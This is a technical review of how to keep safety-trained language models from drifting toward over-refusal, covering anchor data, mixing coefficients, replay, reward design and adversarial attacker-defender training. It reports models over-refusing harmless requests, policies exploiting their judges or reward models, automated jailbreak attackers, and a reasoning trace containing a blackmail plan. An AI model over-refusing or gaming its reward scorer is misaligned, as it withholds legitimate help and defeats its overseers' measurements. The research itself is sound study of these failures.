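Training a model on its own answers preserves its bad habits along with its good ones. Liu and colleagues report that the four starting models in Self-RedTeam that still had their safety training failed to comply with 4 to 13 percent of XSTest's harmless requests. If developers put such refusals into an anchor, each one trains the model to over-refuse. No one appears to have directly measured how much of this habit an unfiltered anchor passes on.

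A safety classifier won't remove the needless refusals, because a refusal is safe. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard to remove harmful answers, and it discarded about 1 percent or less of the Qwen3 models' answers to harmless prompts. Data mixed in to counter refusal drift needs a second check for whether each answer helps.

Lee and colleagues also show what filtering costs. Let α be the share of the model's own answers to a prompt that pass the filter, p₀ the model's original distribution over answers and p₀⁺ that distribution restricted to passing answers. For any set of target answers that pass, with distribution r,

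KL(r ‖ p₀) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p₀⁺)

The second term is zero when the targets are the model's own passing answers, so these targets require the smallest change that satisfies the filter. The first term depends on how often the model's answers already pass. It is 0.03 when 97 percent pass and 3.0 when 5 percent do.

Prompts with a low pass rate tend to drop out of the dataset, though the model needs examples for them most. A strict filter makes this worse. If a model answers a borderline request helpfully half the time, a rule that keeps the request only when all five samples are helpful will keep it 3 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues saw the same problem with harmful prompts. They kept a prompt only if all five sampled responses were safe, and Qwen3-8B's average failure rate on four safety and over-refusal tests rose from 19.6 to 21.3 percent after training.

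Their own method instead tells the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then leaves this instruction out of the training example. It brought the same average down to 4.5 percent. For borderline requests, it might work to do the reverse by telling the model that the request is harmless, then saving the helpful answer without the hint. This is untested here, and the hint could leak into any written reasoning. Drayson used a model without visible reasoning to write Jupiter-N's cultural examples for that reason.

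Factual errors need a different check. An anchor that repeats the model's old mistakes makes them harder to correct but adds no new ones. Rewriting is riskier because it can introduce new errors. Shi and colleagues also tested a method in which the starting model rephrases reference answers, and 14 of the 192 rewrites they checked had lost at least one number. Another rewrite expanded an abbreviation into a name that the source didn't contain.

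A single anchor can cover both ordinary and borderline requests. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses 4,500 Alpaca prompts and 200 from XSTest, all with compliant answers from the starting model. Those XSTest prompts can no longer serve as an independent test of over-refusal.

### Choosing data for a training run

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. List the behaviours to keep, and measure the starting model on each. Include the format in which people will use it, such as long conversations or hidden reasoning.
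2. For borderline compliance, take the harmful training prompts and remove only the harmful intent. Check that the results are harmless. If an attacker keeps changing its prompts, add look-alikes of the new attacks too.
3. For general ability, collect ordinary prompts for every skill on the list. Chat prompts alone may not protect mathematics.
4. Have the starting model answer all of them in the format from step 1.
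5. Remove harmful answers, needless refusals and obvious errors. Where the model refused, sample again or try a hint before turning to an outside author.
6. Add original post-training data for listed skills that the model's own answers cover poorly.
7. Use pretraining text for abilities close to ordinary documents, such as translation. If it comes from another model's corpus, use a KL penalty instead of a likelihood loss.

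## How much to mix in

People use "mixing ratio" for three different quantities. The mixing coefficient, λ, multiplies the anchor loss. The data ratio is the number of anchor examples per reinforcement-learning episode. The gradient share is the part of each update that comes from the anchor:

gradient share = λ‖g_anchor‖ / (‖g_RL‖ + λ‖g_anchor‖)

where ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient. Developers choose λ and the data ratio, but the gradient share also depends on how far the policy has moved. Suppose that λ is 27.8 and the reinforcement-learning gradient always has length 1. If the anchor gradient has length 0.01 early in training, its share is 22 percent. If the policy then drifts until that length reaches 0.05, the share is 58 percent, although nobody has changed a setting.

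The effect of the data ratio depends on whether the software averages or sums the anchor loss over the anchor examples. If it averages, doubling the number of examples leaves the expected gradient from that loss unchanged and only makes it less noisy. If it sums, doubling the number of examples doubles the expected gradient.

Replay can also be weighted without a coefficient. In some of their supervised runs, Marek and colleagues put new and replayed text into one batch and averaged the loss over all of it, so the proportions of the batch set the strength of replay. A batch with a replay fraction ρ has an effective λ of ρ/(1 − ρ), which is 0.25 when a fifth of the batch is replay. In other runs they kept the batches separate, set λ to 10 and made the replay batch a quarter the size of the batch of new text, so each replayed example counted 40 times as much as a new one.

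### Why a coefficient cannot be copied

The log-probability of a passage is a sum over its tokens. Some programs use this sum as the loss, and others divide it by the number of tokens. Programs also differ in whether they sum or average the other terms. *WEFT* (2026), a recipe for training agents to use tools, averages its reinforcement-learning loss over all the tokens in a batch, while the program documented in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* sums the KL penalty over each response.

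Suppose every response has 200 tokens and every anchor example has 1,000. These four coefficients all give the same balance between the two gradients:

| Reinforcement-learning loss | Anchor loss | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Summed over each response | Summed over each example | 27.8 |
| Summed over each response | Averaged over tokens | 27,800 |
| Averaged over tokens | Averaged over tokens | 139 |
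| Averaged over tokens | Summed over each example | 0.139 |

(The updates also differ in overall size, but Adam largely cancels any factor common to both losses.)

Published coefficients are therefore hard to compare. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a family of open models, follows OpenAI's method with a coefficient of 0.5 and about half as much pretraining data as PPO data. OpenAI used a coefficient of 27.8 and eight pretraining examples per episode. A difference in how the two programs average their losses could outweigh the 56-fold gap between the coefficients, so OpenAI's anchor was not necessarily stronger. The scale of the reward also matters, because doubling all rewards halves the anchor's relative strength if the software doesn't normalise them.

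The averaging method also affects which anchor examples count most. If half the examples are borderline requests with 100-token answers and half are general requests with 900-token answers, the borderline half gets 50 percent of the weight when the software averages over examples, but only 10 percent when it averages over tokens. The first few words of a reply usually determine whether the model will help, so adding long general answers could weaken the protection against refusal drift even if λ stays the same.

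### OpenAI's sweeps

Ouyang and colleagues tested a range of coefficients for InstructGPT on 1.3-billion-parameter models. At 20 or above, the models recovered their lost scores on public tests such as SQuADv2 and DROP, though some tests were more sensitive than others. The reward on held-out prompts fell as the coefficient rose, but human ratings barely changed. They chose 27.8 for all three model sizes.

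Without pretraining text, raising the KL coefficient a hundredfold, to 2.0, didn't fully restore the scores, and the reward dropped sharply. For this test the team used the pretrained GPT model as the reference instead of the supervised one, so the KL penalty pulled toward the same kind of model as mixing in pretraining text does. The two methods then differed mainly in the text they acted on, which is good evidence that the choice of text matters.

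With pretraining text mixed in, the KL penalty was still necessary. Human ratings were best when the KL coefficient was around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor when it was 0 or 2.

A single coefficient also worked less evenly across model sizes than the sweep suggests. These are the SQuADv2 scores of the two smaller models:

| Parameters | Examples in prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | yes | 58.86 | 48.11 | 58.33 |
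| 1.3 billion | no | 51.97 | 45.37 | 45.46 |
| 6 billion | yes | 62.33 | 52.34 | 63.78 |
| 6 billion | no | 58.66 | 47.42 | 47.23 |

With worked examples in the prompt, both smaller models recovered almost all of the performance they had lost. Without examples, they recovered none of it, while the 175-billion-parameter model recovered over three quarters of what it had lost. The same coefficient also eliminated the smallest model's gains in truthfulness but not the largest model's. A coefficient that seems right for one model and one style of prompt may be wrong for others.

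The length of the run matters too. Ouyang and colleagues trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models for 512,000 episodes, twice the usual number. Early on, the models scored above GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2, but they later fell slightly below it. A coefficient chosen on short runs may therefore be too small for a long one.

### How many examples per episode

Ouyang and colleagues varied the number of pretraining examples per episode while holding the coefficient constant. With 4, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training. With 32, human ratings were better in early tests, but training took several times as long. They chose 8 as a compromise, since it only doubled the training time.

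| Data ratio | Pretraining examples per 512 episodes | Sampling noise, relative to a ratio of 4 | Training time, relative to no anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,048 | 1 | about 1.5 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 0.71 | 2 |
| 32 | 16,384 | 0.35 | about 5 |

(The times for 4 and 32 are estimates that assume each example costs the same to process.)

The noise column follows from the fact that the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Going from 4 to 32 gives eight times as many examples, so it cuts the noise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

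The pretraining loss probably rose at the lower ratio because of gradient noise, since the average pull should have been the same. Near a minimum of that loss, a random step in almost any direction raises it. The coefficient λ amplifies this noise along with the signal, so a developer who multiplies λ by four needs 16 times as many examples to keep the noise at the same level. Noise also inflates the measured length of the anchor gradient, so averaging the gradients over many batches before taking their lengths gives a more accurate estimate of the gradient share.

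Changing the loss is sometimes more efficient than adding data. On text written by the original model, a likelihood loss and a KL penalty have the same average gradient, but Marek and colleagues point out that the KL gradient is less noisy because it uses the probabilities of every possible next token, not just the one that appears. The KL penalty requires running the original model on the anchor text or storing its probabilities.

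### Signs of too much or too little

*Qwen Technical Report* (Alibaba, 2023) doesn't give a value for the coefficient, but it reports that the policy had trouble learning from the reward model when the coefficient was too large, and that the alignment tax hardly fell when it was too small. Alibaba's researchers also found that pretraining gradients worked only with far more pretraining data than PPO data. This matches OpenAI's experience, but InternLM2 used half as much pretraining data as PPO data.

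With Qwen's reward model, a KL coefficient of 0.04 was enough to protect common sense and reading comprehension, and only code and mathematics needed further protection. OpenAI, by contrast, couldn't protect reading comprehension with a KL penalty at any strength it tried. The Qwen team limits its finding to one reward model, so other developers can't tell from these results whether they need an anchor. Any sweep should therefore include a run with λ set to zero.

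More recent reinforcement-learning experiments show that adding even a small amount of pretraining text can lower reasoning scores. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) starts from runs that already mix reinforcement learning with midtraining data, which is curated text from the stage after general pretraining. It then adds pretraining text with about 10 percent as many tokens as the midtraining responses. This reduced the loss on held-out pretraining text in all eight configurations, but it usually lowered reasoning scores too. The number of reinforcement-learning updates was the same with and without the extra text, so a shorter run can't explain the lower scores.

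*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theory of how the amount of replay affects what the model keeps. In a simplified model of supervised training, old and new behaviour compete for the same probability, so if 10 percent of the training data is old, the best solution gives the old behaviour 10 percent of the probability. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the form of replay the paper studies doesn't change the best solution and only helps training reach it with batches of limited size. An anchor does change the objective, so the supervised case is probably the better guide to its effect. But a real prompt usually shows which behaviour is wanted, so a small share of replay can preserve much more than the simplified model implies.

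Results from supervised training suggest that replay doesn't always slow learning. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained 150-million-parameter models on web text and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. In the second stage, they replaced between 25 and 87.5 percent of the steps with more web text. In all three subjects, some replay gave a lower loss on the new material than none. Matching that improvement without replay would have taken 1.09 to 1.87 times as much new data. The best fraction varied, and code, which the web text largely excluded, tolerated the least replay.

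Replaying general instruction data also helped 8-billion-parameter Llama models, improving their accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5 percent. However, with a replay fraction of ρ, processing the same amount of new data takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps, or twice as many at 50 percent and eight times as many at 87.5 percent.

This benefit may be smaller in reinforcement learning. Kotha and Liang think replay helps partly by keeping a model from overfitting to a small dataset, which they repeated many times. In online training, the policy keeps generating new responses, although the prompts repeat. OpenAI's run, for example, drew 256,000 episodes from about 31,000 prompts.

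### Replay and the learning rate

A low learning rate also limits forgetting, so its effect can be mistaken for the anchor's. Marek and colleagues measured both effects in supervised training, using tiny models of 6 million parameters trained on English and then on Spanish, always stopping at the same Spanish loss. Without replay, lower learning rates preserved more English, with diminishing returns, but training took proportionally more steps, about ten times as many at a tenth of the rate. With replay, the models could learn Spanish quickly at a high rate without forgetting much English.

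Similarly, mixing in pretraining text made OpenAI's PPO runs less sensitive to the learning rate. But a higher rate makes the policy respond faster to flaws in the reward, and mixing in ordinary text wouldn't necessarily prevent that. Developers who raise the learning rate after adding this text should therefore repeat their safety tests.

No coefficient helps if the model has no spare capacity to learn new behaviour. When Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens before teaching it Spanish, it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Changing the coefficient only changed how much English it lost in exchange for Spanish. Large models are less likely to reach this limit.

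### Adjusting the coefficient during training

Some methods adjust a weight automatically to meet a constraint, but the best-known ones adjust the weight on safety, not the anchor. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. The developers set a limit on average cost, and a multiplier, m, rises while the policy exceeds that limit and falls otherwise. The update has the form

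(reward gradient − m × cost gradient) / (1 + m) + γ × anchor gradient

where each gradient points toward an increase in its own quantity, which for the anchor is the log-probability of the chosen text. If m rises from 1 to 9, the weight on helpfulness falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the weight on avoiding harm rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while γ stays the same. An anchor made of helpful answers would then supply more of the pressure to help, simply because the reward supplies less. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same arrangement for models that also take images, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. Neither adjusts γ to meet a limit on over-refusal.

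Adjusting the replay itself is more common in other fields. *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026) uses supervised training to teach a model to outline structures in heart ultrasound images. After each pass through the data, the software measures how far the score on each earlier task has fallen below its best value. It averages these drops without letting improvements on one task cancel losses on another. It then smooths the average over time and uses it to set the replay coefficient for the next pass, within fixed limits.

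A similar rule could protect benign compliance, c:

new λ = λ + a × (c_min − c), kept between λ_min and λ_max

Here c_min is the lowest acceptable compliance and a sets the speed of adjustment. If c_min is 95 percent, c is 91 percent and a is 10, λ rises by 0.4. The upper limit matters because more helpful examples can make attacks easier, as they did in most of Self-RedTeam's models. The measurements also need smoothing, because with 250 test prompts and a true compliance rate of 95 percent, the standard error is 1.4 points. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a rule in online safety training.

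Another approach keeps λ fixed and applies the anchor only where the policy has moved. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) saves correct answers from the starting policy and trains on a token only if its probability has since fallen below the starting value. With saved answers to borderline requests, the anchor would do nothing until safety training made those answers less likely. It would make up a smaller share of each update than a constant anchor, but it couldn't correct over-refusal that the starting model already had.

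*Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) also replays general data during reinforcement learning, and it reweights the objectives according to their recent progress and instability. The reweighting saves manual tuning but doesn't enforce a limit, so a model could become steadily more reluctant while all its training losses looked normal.

### A tuning procedure

No one appears to have published a sweep of an anchor coefficient in online safety training either, so developers have to run their own. A reasonable procedure follows.

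1. **Set the limits before training.** Choose a maximum attack success rate, a minimum benign compliance and a maximum loss of general ability. Measure the starting model on all three, using enough prompts to detect the differences that matter.
2. **Check the software.** Find out whether each loss is a sum or an average, and log the lengths of the two gradients separately.
3. **Sweep λ on a small model from the same family.** Start with zero, then use steps of about a factor of three, from a gradient share of a few percent up to one at which the reward stops improving. Keep the data, reward and learning rate fixed.
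4. **Check the data ratio.** If the loss on held-out anchor text rises during training, try doubling the number of examples before raising λ.
5. **Plot attack success against benign compliance, with one point per run.** Discard any run that another beats on both without losing general ability, then see which of the rest meet all the limits.
6. **Confirm the choice at full size and full length.** Also try a value on either side, and use prompts that played no part in the choice.

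With invented numbers, the results of a sweep might look like this:

| λ | Attack success | Benign compliance | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 82% | −6 points |
| 0.1 | 9% | 88% | −4 points |
| 0.3 | 11% | 93% | −1.5 points |
| 1 | 16% | 95% | −0.5 points |
| 3 | 30% | 96% | 0 points |

If the limits are at most 15 percent attack success, at least 92 percent compliance and a loss of no more than 2 points, only λ = 0.3 is acceptable. If the compliance limit were 95 percent, no value in the table would meet all three limits. The developers would then need to try different anchor data or change the reward and the prompts, because changing λ only moves the model along this trade-off.

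Real sweeps are noisier. Attack success varied by ±0.081 among Self-RedTeam's eight copies of the abliterated Llama. If that is a standard deviation, the difference between two coefficients with four runs each would have a standard error of about 0.06. Differences of a few points, like those at the top of the table, would be too small to distinguish from noise. Testing a few widely spaced values several times each is therefore better than testing many values once.

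A sweep on a small model takes little compute, but its result doesn't always hold for a large one. Kotha and Liang found that replay helped about equally as they made their models up to four times larger, so they suggest tuning on a small model. But Wang and colleagues note that only the small models lost ability in Anthropic's early safety training. A sweep on a small model could therefore lead developers to choose an anchor that the large model doesn't need, which would lengthen training and might make the model somewhat less safe.

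## Changing the reward and the prompts instead

If over-refusal comes mostly from a reward that favours refusing, developers can correct the reward instead of counteracting it with an anchor. They do this by adding harmless prompts to the reinforcement learning and rewarding the policy for answering them well. Several recent recipes take this approach without an anchor.

### How the two signals differ

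If the policy answers a harmless request with probability p and otherwise refuses, a reward of 1 for answering and 0 for refusing moves the log-odds of answering, log(p / (1 − p)), by an average amount proportional to p(1 − p). A likelihood loss on a saved answer moves the log-odds in proportion to 1 − p.

| Probability of answering | Push from the reward | Push from the saved answer |
|---|---|---|
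| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

When refusal is nearly certain, the saved answer pushes a hundred times as hard, because the policy rarely writes an answer for the reward to reinforce. (GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, which narrows the gap if the group contains at least one answer.)

The reward scores what the policy currently writes, so it can reinforce an answer better than any saved one. It also directly makes refusals less likely, and it works on prompts that an attacker has just invented, for which nobody has written an answer. But it depends on a scorer that can recognise a good answer.

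*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* roughly compares the two signals in its TARS experiments. The researchers trained the policy either by rewarding its own responses or by fine-tuning it on eight DeepSeek-R1 answers to each of the same prompts. Reinforcement learning gave a better balance between resisting attacks and answering XSTest's harmless requests. Changing the share of harmful prompts hardly affected the supervised models, which the researchers found overfitted easily. Because the experiment compared two complete training methods, it provides little evidence about adding a small supervised term to reinforcement learning.

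### Choosing the harmless prompts

When the TARS researchers trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly reached its maximum and responses became much shorter. Any safe text earns the maximum reward on a harmful prompt. A model asked how to make a Molotov cocktail could score well with a flat refusal, a remark that cocktails are sweet, or an empty response, none of which requires it to reason about the request.

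The researchers then mixed in two kinds of harmless prompt: ordinary instructions from UltraFeedback, a public collection, and borderline requests from the easier part of OR-Bench. The reward depends on the kind of prompt:

- **Harmful prompt:** 1 if the highest score from a harm classifier is below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus that score.
- **Harmless prompt:** a score between 0 and 1 from a general preference model, which tends to mark refusals down.

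A response that breaks the reasoning format gets zero in either case.

The model reasoned for longer when trained with more harmless prompts. Adding the borderline requests also reduced refusals on XSTest without making the model noticeably easier to attack. On unrelated tasks, the models did at least as well as the supervised ones and sometimes better than the model they started from. This recipe therefore apparently needed no anchor to protect general ability. These results all come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

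Changing the prompt mixture involves the same kind of trade-off as changing a mixing coefficient. The researchers varied the harmful share of 2,000 prompts from 10 to 90 percent, and a larger share made the model both safer and more likely to refuse. They also tried scoring harmful prompts with the general preference model. The results lay close to the same trade-off curve but covered less of it, and this method produced no very safe models.

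### Safety as a small part of a large mixture

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach at a much larger scale. Beam, the company's first open-weight model, has 501 billion parameters, which anyone can download. Reflection AI trained two "teacher" models, one for coding and other agent work and one for alignment. It then merged them into Beam by distillation, training Beam to imitate the teachers on responses that Beam wrote itself.

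Safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5 percent in the alignment teacher's reinforcement learning, with one harmless task for every five harmful ones. If the weights correspond to numbers of prompts, harmful safety tasks made up about 4.2 percent of the whole mixture and harmless ones about 0.8 percent. The other 95 percent covered conversation, instruction-following, factual accuracy, long documents and tool use. The policy passed a harmless safety task only by answering, and a harmful one only by refusing or "pivoting", which means helping with a different, safe goal.

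Reflection AI measured the results with its own test, which has 100 human-written conversations in each of 15 categories of harm. The final model refused or pivoted on 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. The company also gives the relative change at each stage, from which one can estimate the earlier scores:

| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
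|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | about 86% | about 83% |
| After reinforcement learning | about 93% | about 74% |
| After distillation | 88.9% | 81.5% |

(The estimates assume that each change is relative to the stage before. The changes were +8.3 and −10.5 percent during reinforcement learning, then −4.4 and +9.9 percent during distillation.)

The alignment teacher drifted toward refusal even though its training rewarded answers to harmless prompts. Reflection AI saw the same pattern throughout Beam's development. The 1:5 ratio is an obvious possible cause, since the other 95 percent of the mixture may have been too unlike the harmful prompts to prevent refusals of borderline requests. But the company reports no run with a different ratio.

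Most of the lost compliance came back during distillation, possibly because the student also learned from the coding teacher, which had not gone through the same safety training. If so, distillation worked rather like an anchor, pulling the model toward the behaviour of a second model that refused less. Beam is therefore weak evidence that rewards alone can prevent refusal drift.

The harmless requests in this test all relate to a category of harm, and many appear in conversations that also contain harmful ones. Beam answered 87.7 percent of the clearly harmless requests and 70.8 percent of those in a grey area. On 100,000 ordinary user prompts from a public collection, it refused only 2.3 percent and pivoted on another 1.1 percent.

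In earlier runs, Reflection AI increased the alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the data and recipe the same. Over-refusal fell by 48.7 percent in relative terms on a preliminary version of the test, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1 percent. This fits the idea that refusing raises reward most for a policy that can't tell harmful and harmless prompts apart. A larger model may be better at telling them apart, in which case experiments on small models could exaggerate how much a large model will drift.

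### Rewarding help within safety limits

A judge that only asks whether the model answered or refused gives no credit for anything in between. OpenAI replaced this choice in GPT-5's safety training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward with two factors, each between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety score measures how well the response follows OpenAI's content policy, and it is lower for more serious violations. A response can earn the helpfulness score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. The reward is zero for a dangerous answer, even a helpful one, and low for a bare refusal, even a safe one.

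Suppose, for illustration, that a bare refusal scores 0.1, a general answer without operational detail scores 0.6, and a fully detailed answer scores 1 if the policy allows it and 0 if not. The detailed answer has the highest expected reward if the chance that it is allowed exceeds 60 percent, and otherwise the general answer does. A bare refusal is never the best choice, so the model has no incentive to refuse outright, but an overcautious model can still give vague answers to harmless questions.

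Yuan and colleagues tested the reward by training two models that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the model trained with the new reward was safer than the refusal-trained model on "dual-use" requests, which could serve good or bad ends, and about as safe on the rest. On OpenAI's four-point scale, it scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on malicious prompts, because it offered alternatives instead of just declining. The gains on benign and dual-use prompts were small. In a separate comparison, human reviewers judged 90 percent of its responses safe, against 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found its response more helpful 53 percent of the time and the other model's 30 percent.

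The largest improvement was thus on malicious prompts, where over-refusal isn't the problem. The helpfulness scores also exclude responses judged unsafe, so the two averages cover somewhat different sets of responses. Both models shared the rest of their post-training, so the comparison can't show whether this reward would protect general ability without that training.

### Rewarding the reasoning separately

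Kim and Kumar argue that safety-trained models often decide first and then write reasoning that only justifies the decision. Their method, SEAR, rewards the model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and for giving a safe final answer. The idea is that a model that has followed the harmful reading of a request can better judge whether that reading is correct. Training uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and a tenth of the harmless ones come from OR-Bench. On these, the reward is the average of a general helpfulness score and a judge's score for not refusing.

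The first version added the reasoning score and the answer score together and applied the sum to the whole response. The answers soon became fully safe, so only the reasoning score could still improve. The reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful, which made over-refusal worse. Kim and Kumar then skipped responses whose answers were already fully safe, but the harmful exploration faded. The third version worked by applying the reasoning score only to the reasoning tokens and the answer score only to the answer tokens. All three versions trained on the same kinds of prompt, so including harmless prompts doesn't protect a model from a badly assigned reward.

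SEAR's final model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resistance to attacks and compliance with borderline requests. The same training with a reward for the answer alone scored 0.892, and a TARS model with 7 billion parameters, nearly five times as many as SEAR, scored 0.909. These gaps are hard to interpret because the measure is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared rates. A model that blocked every attack by refusing every request would still score 0.71. The version with summed rewards scored 0.910 despite its trouble during training. However, Kim and Kumar averaged the parameters of four runs for each method, which may have hidden some of that trouble.

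Developers would also have to keep SEAR's reasoning from users, because the reward makes only the final answer safe. In one of the paper's examples, the reasoning contains a plan for blackmail, though the final answer is a refusal.

### Training against an attacker without an anchor

AdvGame is the closest alternative to Self-RedTeam because it also trains a defender against a live attacker. Paulus and colleagues use separate models for the two roles and no supervised examples. The full algorithm in their appendix has one preference loss for the attacker and one for the defender, each with a frozen reference model, and no likelihood loss on saved answers.

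One round of the defender's training works as follows.

1. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless seed prompt. A judge discards the rewrite if it has changed the meaning.
2. The defender writes two responses to it.
3. The judge compares them. For a harmless seed it prefers the one that complies more fully. For a harmful seed it prefers the better "deflection", which engages with the user and offers safe information nearby.
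4. The software updates the defender along w × (∇ log π(better) − ∇ log π(worse)). The weight w shrinks as the defender comes to favour the better response more strongly than the reference model does.

Because the judge is told whether the seed was harmless, suspicious wording can't make refusing a harmless prompt count as the right answer. In Self-RedTeam, a classifier's mistake can do that. Comparing pairs also helps when both responses refuse, because the judge still picks the less unhelpful one and the defender learns from the difference. Even for harmful prompts, the judge's sample instructions give a plain refusal at most a middling score.

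The attacker earns reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. If the attacker's reward were just the defender's with the sign reversed, the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection.

Paulus and colleagues also used GRPO to train a version in which the judge scores each response. All figures below are percentages. The last two columns compare open-ended answers with those of another model. Higher is better in every column except the one for attacks.

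| Model | WildJailbreak attacks | WildJailbreak harmless prompts answered | XSTest harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 69.6 | 100.0 | 82.4 | 29.9 | 55.5 |
| AdvGame, pairs | 8.5 | 94.4 | 81.2 | 27.6 | 61.3 |
| AdvGame, scores | 22.3 | 93.6 | 85.2 | 25.4 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 58.6 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 29.9 | 33.6 |
| AdvGame, pairs | 6.4 | 69.9 | 88.0 | 32.8 | 41.0 |
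| AdvGame, scores | 1.5 | 45.6 | 80.8 | 18.3 | 20.7 |

With paired judging, Qwen became much harder to attack and lost little. (The much larger fall on XSTest that Bullwinkel and colleagues list for this defender may come mostly from a difference in testing, since Paulus and colleagues, who tested both models in the same way, found a fall of only 1.2 points.)

Llama also kept its general ability, with its MMLU score falling only from 69.3 to 69.1. But it now refused three in ten of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which are structured like jailbreaks, though it answered more of XSTest's harmless prompts, which only contain alarming words. It also remained vulnerable to "Do Anything Now" prompts, where attack success fell only from 49.3 to 42.0 percent.

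Paulus and colleagues think the Llama defender never learned to answer the hardest harmless prompts because its attacker was too weak to produce them. They suggest adding a varied set of such prompts to the training data. Training the Llama defender against the Qwen attacker would test their explanation, but they don't report such a run.

AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam, which needed an anchor, in two ways, either of which could have protected its defender's general ability. The defender answers in its ordinary chat format instead of a new reasoning template, and it shares no parameters with the attacker. These differences can't be the whole explanation, because Llama lost over a third of its AlpacaEval win rate in the version with individual scores, which has both features. A paired judge may help because it can still prefer the clearer of two answers after the defender has learned to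 comply.

AdvGame's safety also depends heavily on a running average of the defender's recent parameters, which generates the responses used for training and becomes the final model. Without this average, attack success on Qwen rose from 8.5 to 49.5 percent. But in the version with individual scores, generating responses from the average raised attack success from 22.3 to 55.6 percent, so developers can't assume that it will suit their own algorithm. AdvGame also takes a lot of compute, with runs of up to 48 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 chips.

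### When an anchor still adds something

A better reward should be enough when the policy already answers harmless prompts some of the time, the judge recognises good answers, and the prompts cover what developers want to keep. AdvGame on Qwen nearly meets all three conditions. An anchor becomes more useful when one of them is not met.

**The judge is wrong.** Suppose a judge mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one and gives refusing a reward of a. Using the same two-option model as before, an anchor on a saved answer to that request changes the total push on the log-odds of answering to

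(1 − p)(λ − a p)

This is zero when p = λ/a. If λ is 0.3 and a is 1, the policy settles at answering 30 percent of the time. Without the anchor, it would end up always refusing. The anchor limits the shift toward refusing, but correcting the judge would remove its cause.

Bad judging is hard to notice from the training curves. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score responses one at a time and built the pairs from those scores, the rewards looked better but attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5 to 30.8 percent. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards, and they suspect the policy was again exploiting its scorer. Reflection AI had a similar problem with an early version of its alignment teacher, whose conversation quality improved, then collapsed as it learned to exploit its reward model. The company collected new human ratings every two weeks to recalibrate its judges.

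**No prompt covers the behaviour.** Reflection AI trained its alignment teacher on tasks in which users left out information it had to ask for. The teacher then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The company reduced the problem by penalising needless questions and unwarranted refusals. This worked because someone had noticed the habit and could describe it to a judge. Mixing in broad text requires no judge and can protect abilities that nobody thought to test, as InstructGPT's pretraining mix did for translation.

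**The policy almost never shows the behaviour.** The reward then has little or nothing to reinforce. Reflection AI wanted Beam to admit when it didn't know a fact, but the early model rarely did. The company therefore fine-tuned it on examples of such admissions before rewarding them. The same approach should work for helpful answers to requests that a model nearly always refuses. If a short supervised stage makes those answers common enough for the reward to reinforce, developers don't need to keep the examples in every later update. If refusals return during reinforcement learning, an anchor can keep supplying the helpful answers.

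Correcting the reward and prompts first means any anchor added later can be smaller and aimed at whatever is still missing. AdvGame's Llama defender, for example, kept its general ability, so replaying ordinary answers would probably do little for it. Replaying helpful answers to harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks might do more, but so might using the same prompts in the game without saved answers. Nobody appears to have compared these two options.

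## Testing whether refusal drift is prevented or hidden

An anchor may keep measured refusals low by stopping safety training from making the model more reluctant to answer. Or it may only teach the model to answer requests like those in the anchor data, while the model becomes more reluctant to answer others. Compliance scores on familiar requests can be the same in both cases, so developers need tests that can distinguish them.

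### Defining hidden drift

Refusal drift is hidden if refusals stay low on requests like those in the anchor data but rise on other harmless requests. It is also hidden if refusals stay low everywhere while the anchor is in use but rise when developers remove it and continue reinforcement learning. An anchor has prevented drift if neither happens.

The removal test needs a control, such as a run from the same starting model that never had an anchor, because the reward may favour refusing as much after removal as it did at the start. If refusals return faster after removal than they first appeared in the control, the anchored model had already changed and the anchor was hiding it. If they return at the same pace, the anchor prevented the drift, but only while it was on. Refusals may also not return at all, since a defender that has learned to tell harmful and harmless prompts apart gains nothing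 from extra refusals under a balanced reward.

| Refusals on requests like the anchor data | Refusals on other harmless requests | After removing the anchor | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Stay low | Prevented |
| Low | Low | Return at the control's pace | Held back only while the anchor is on |
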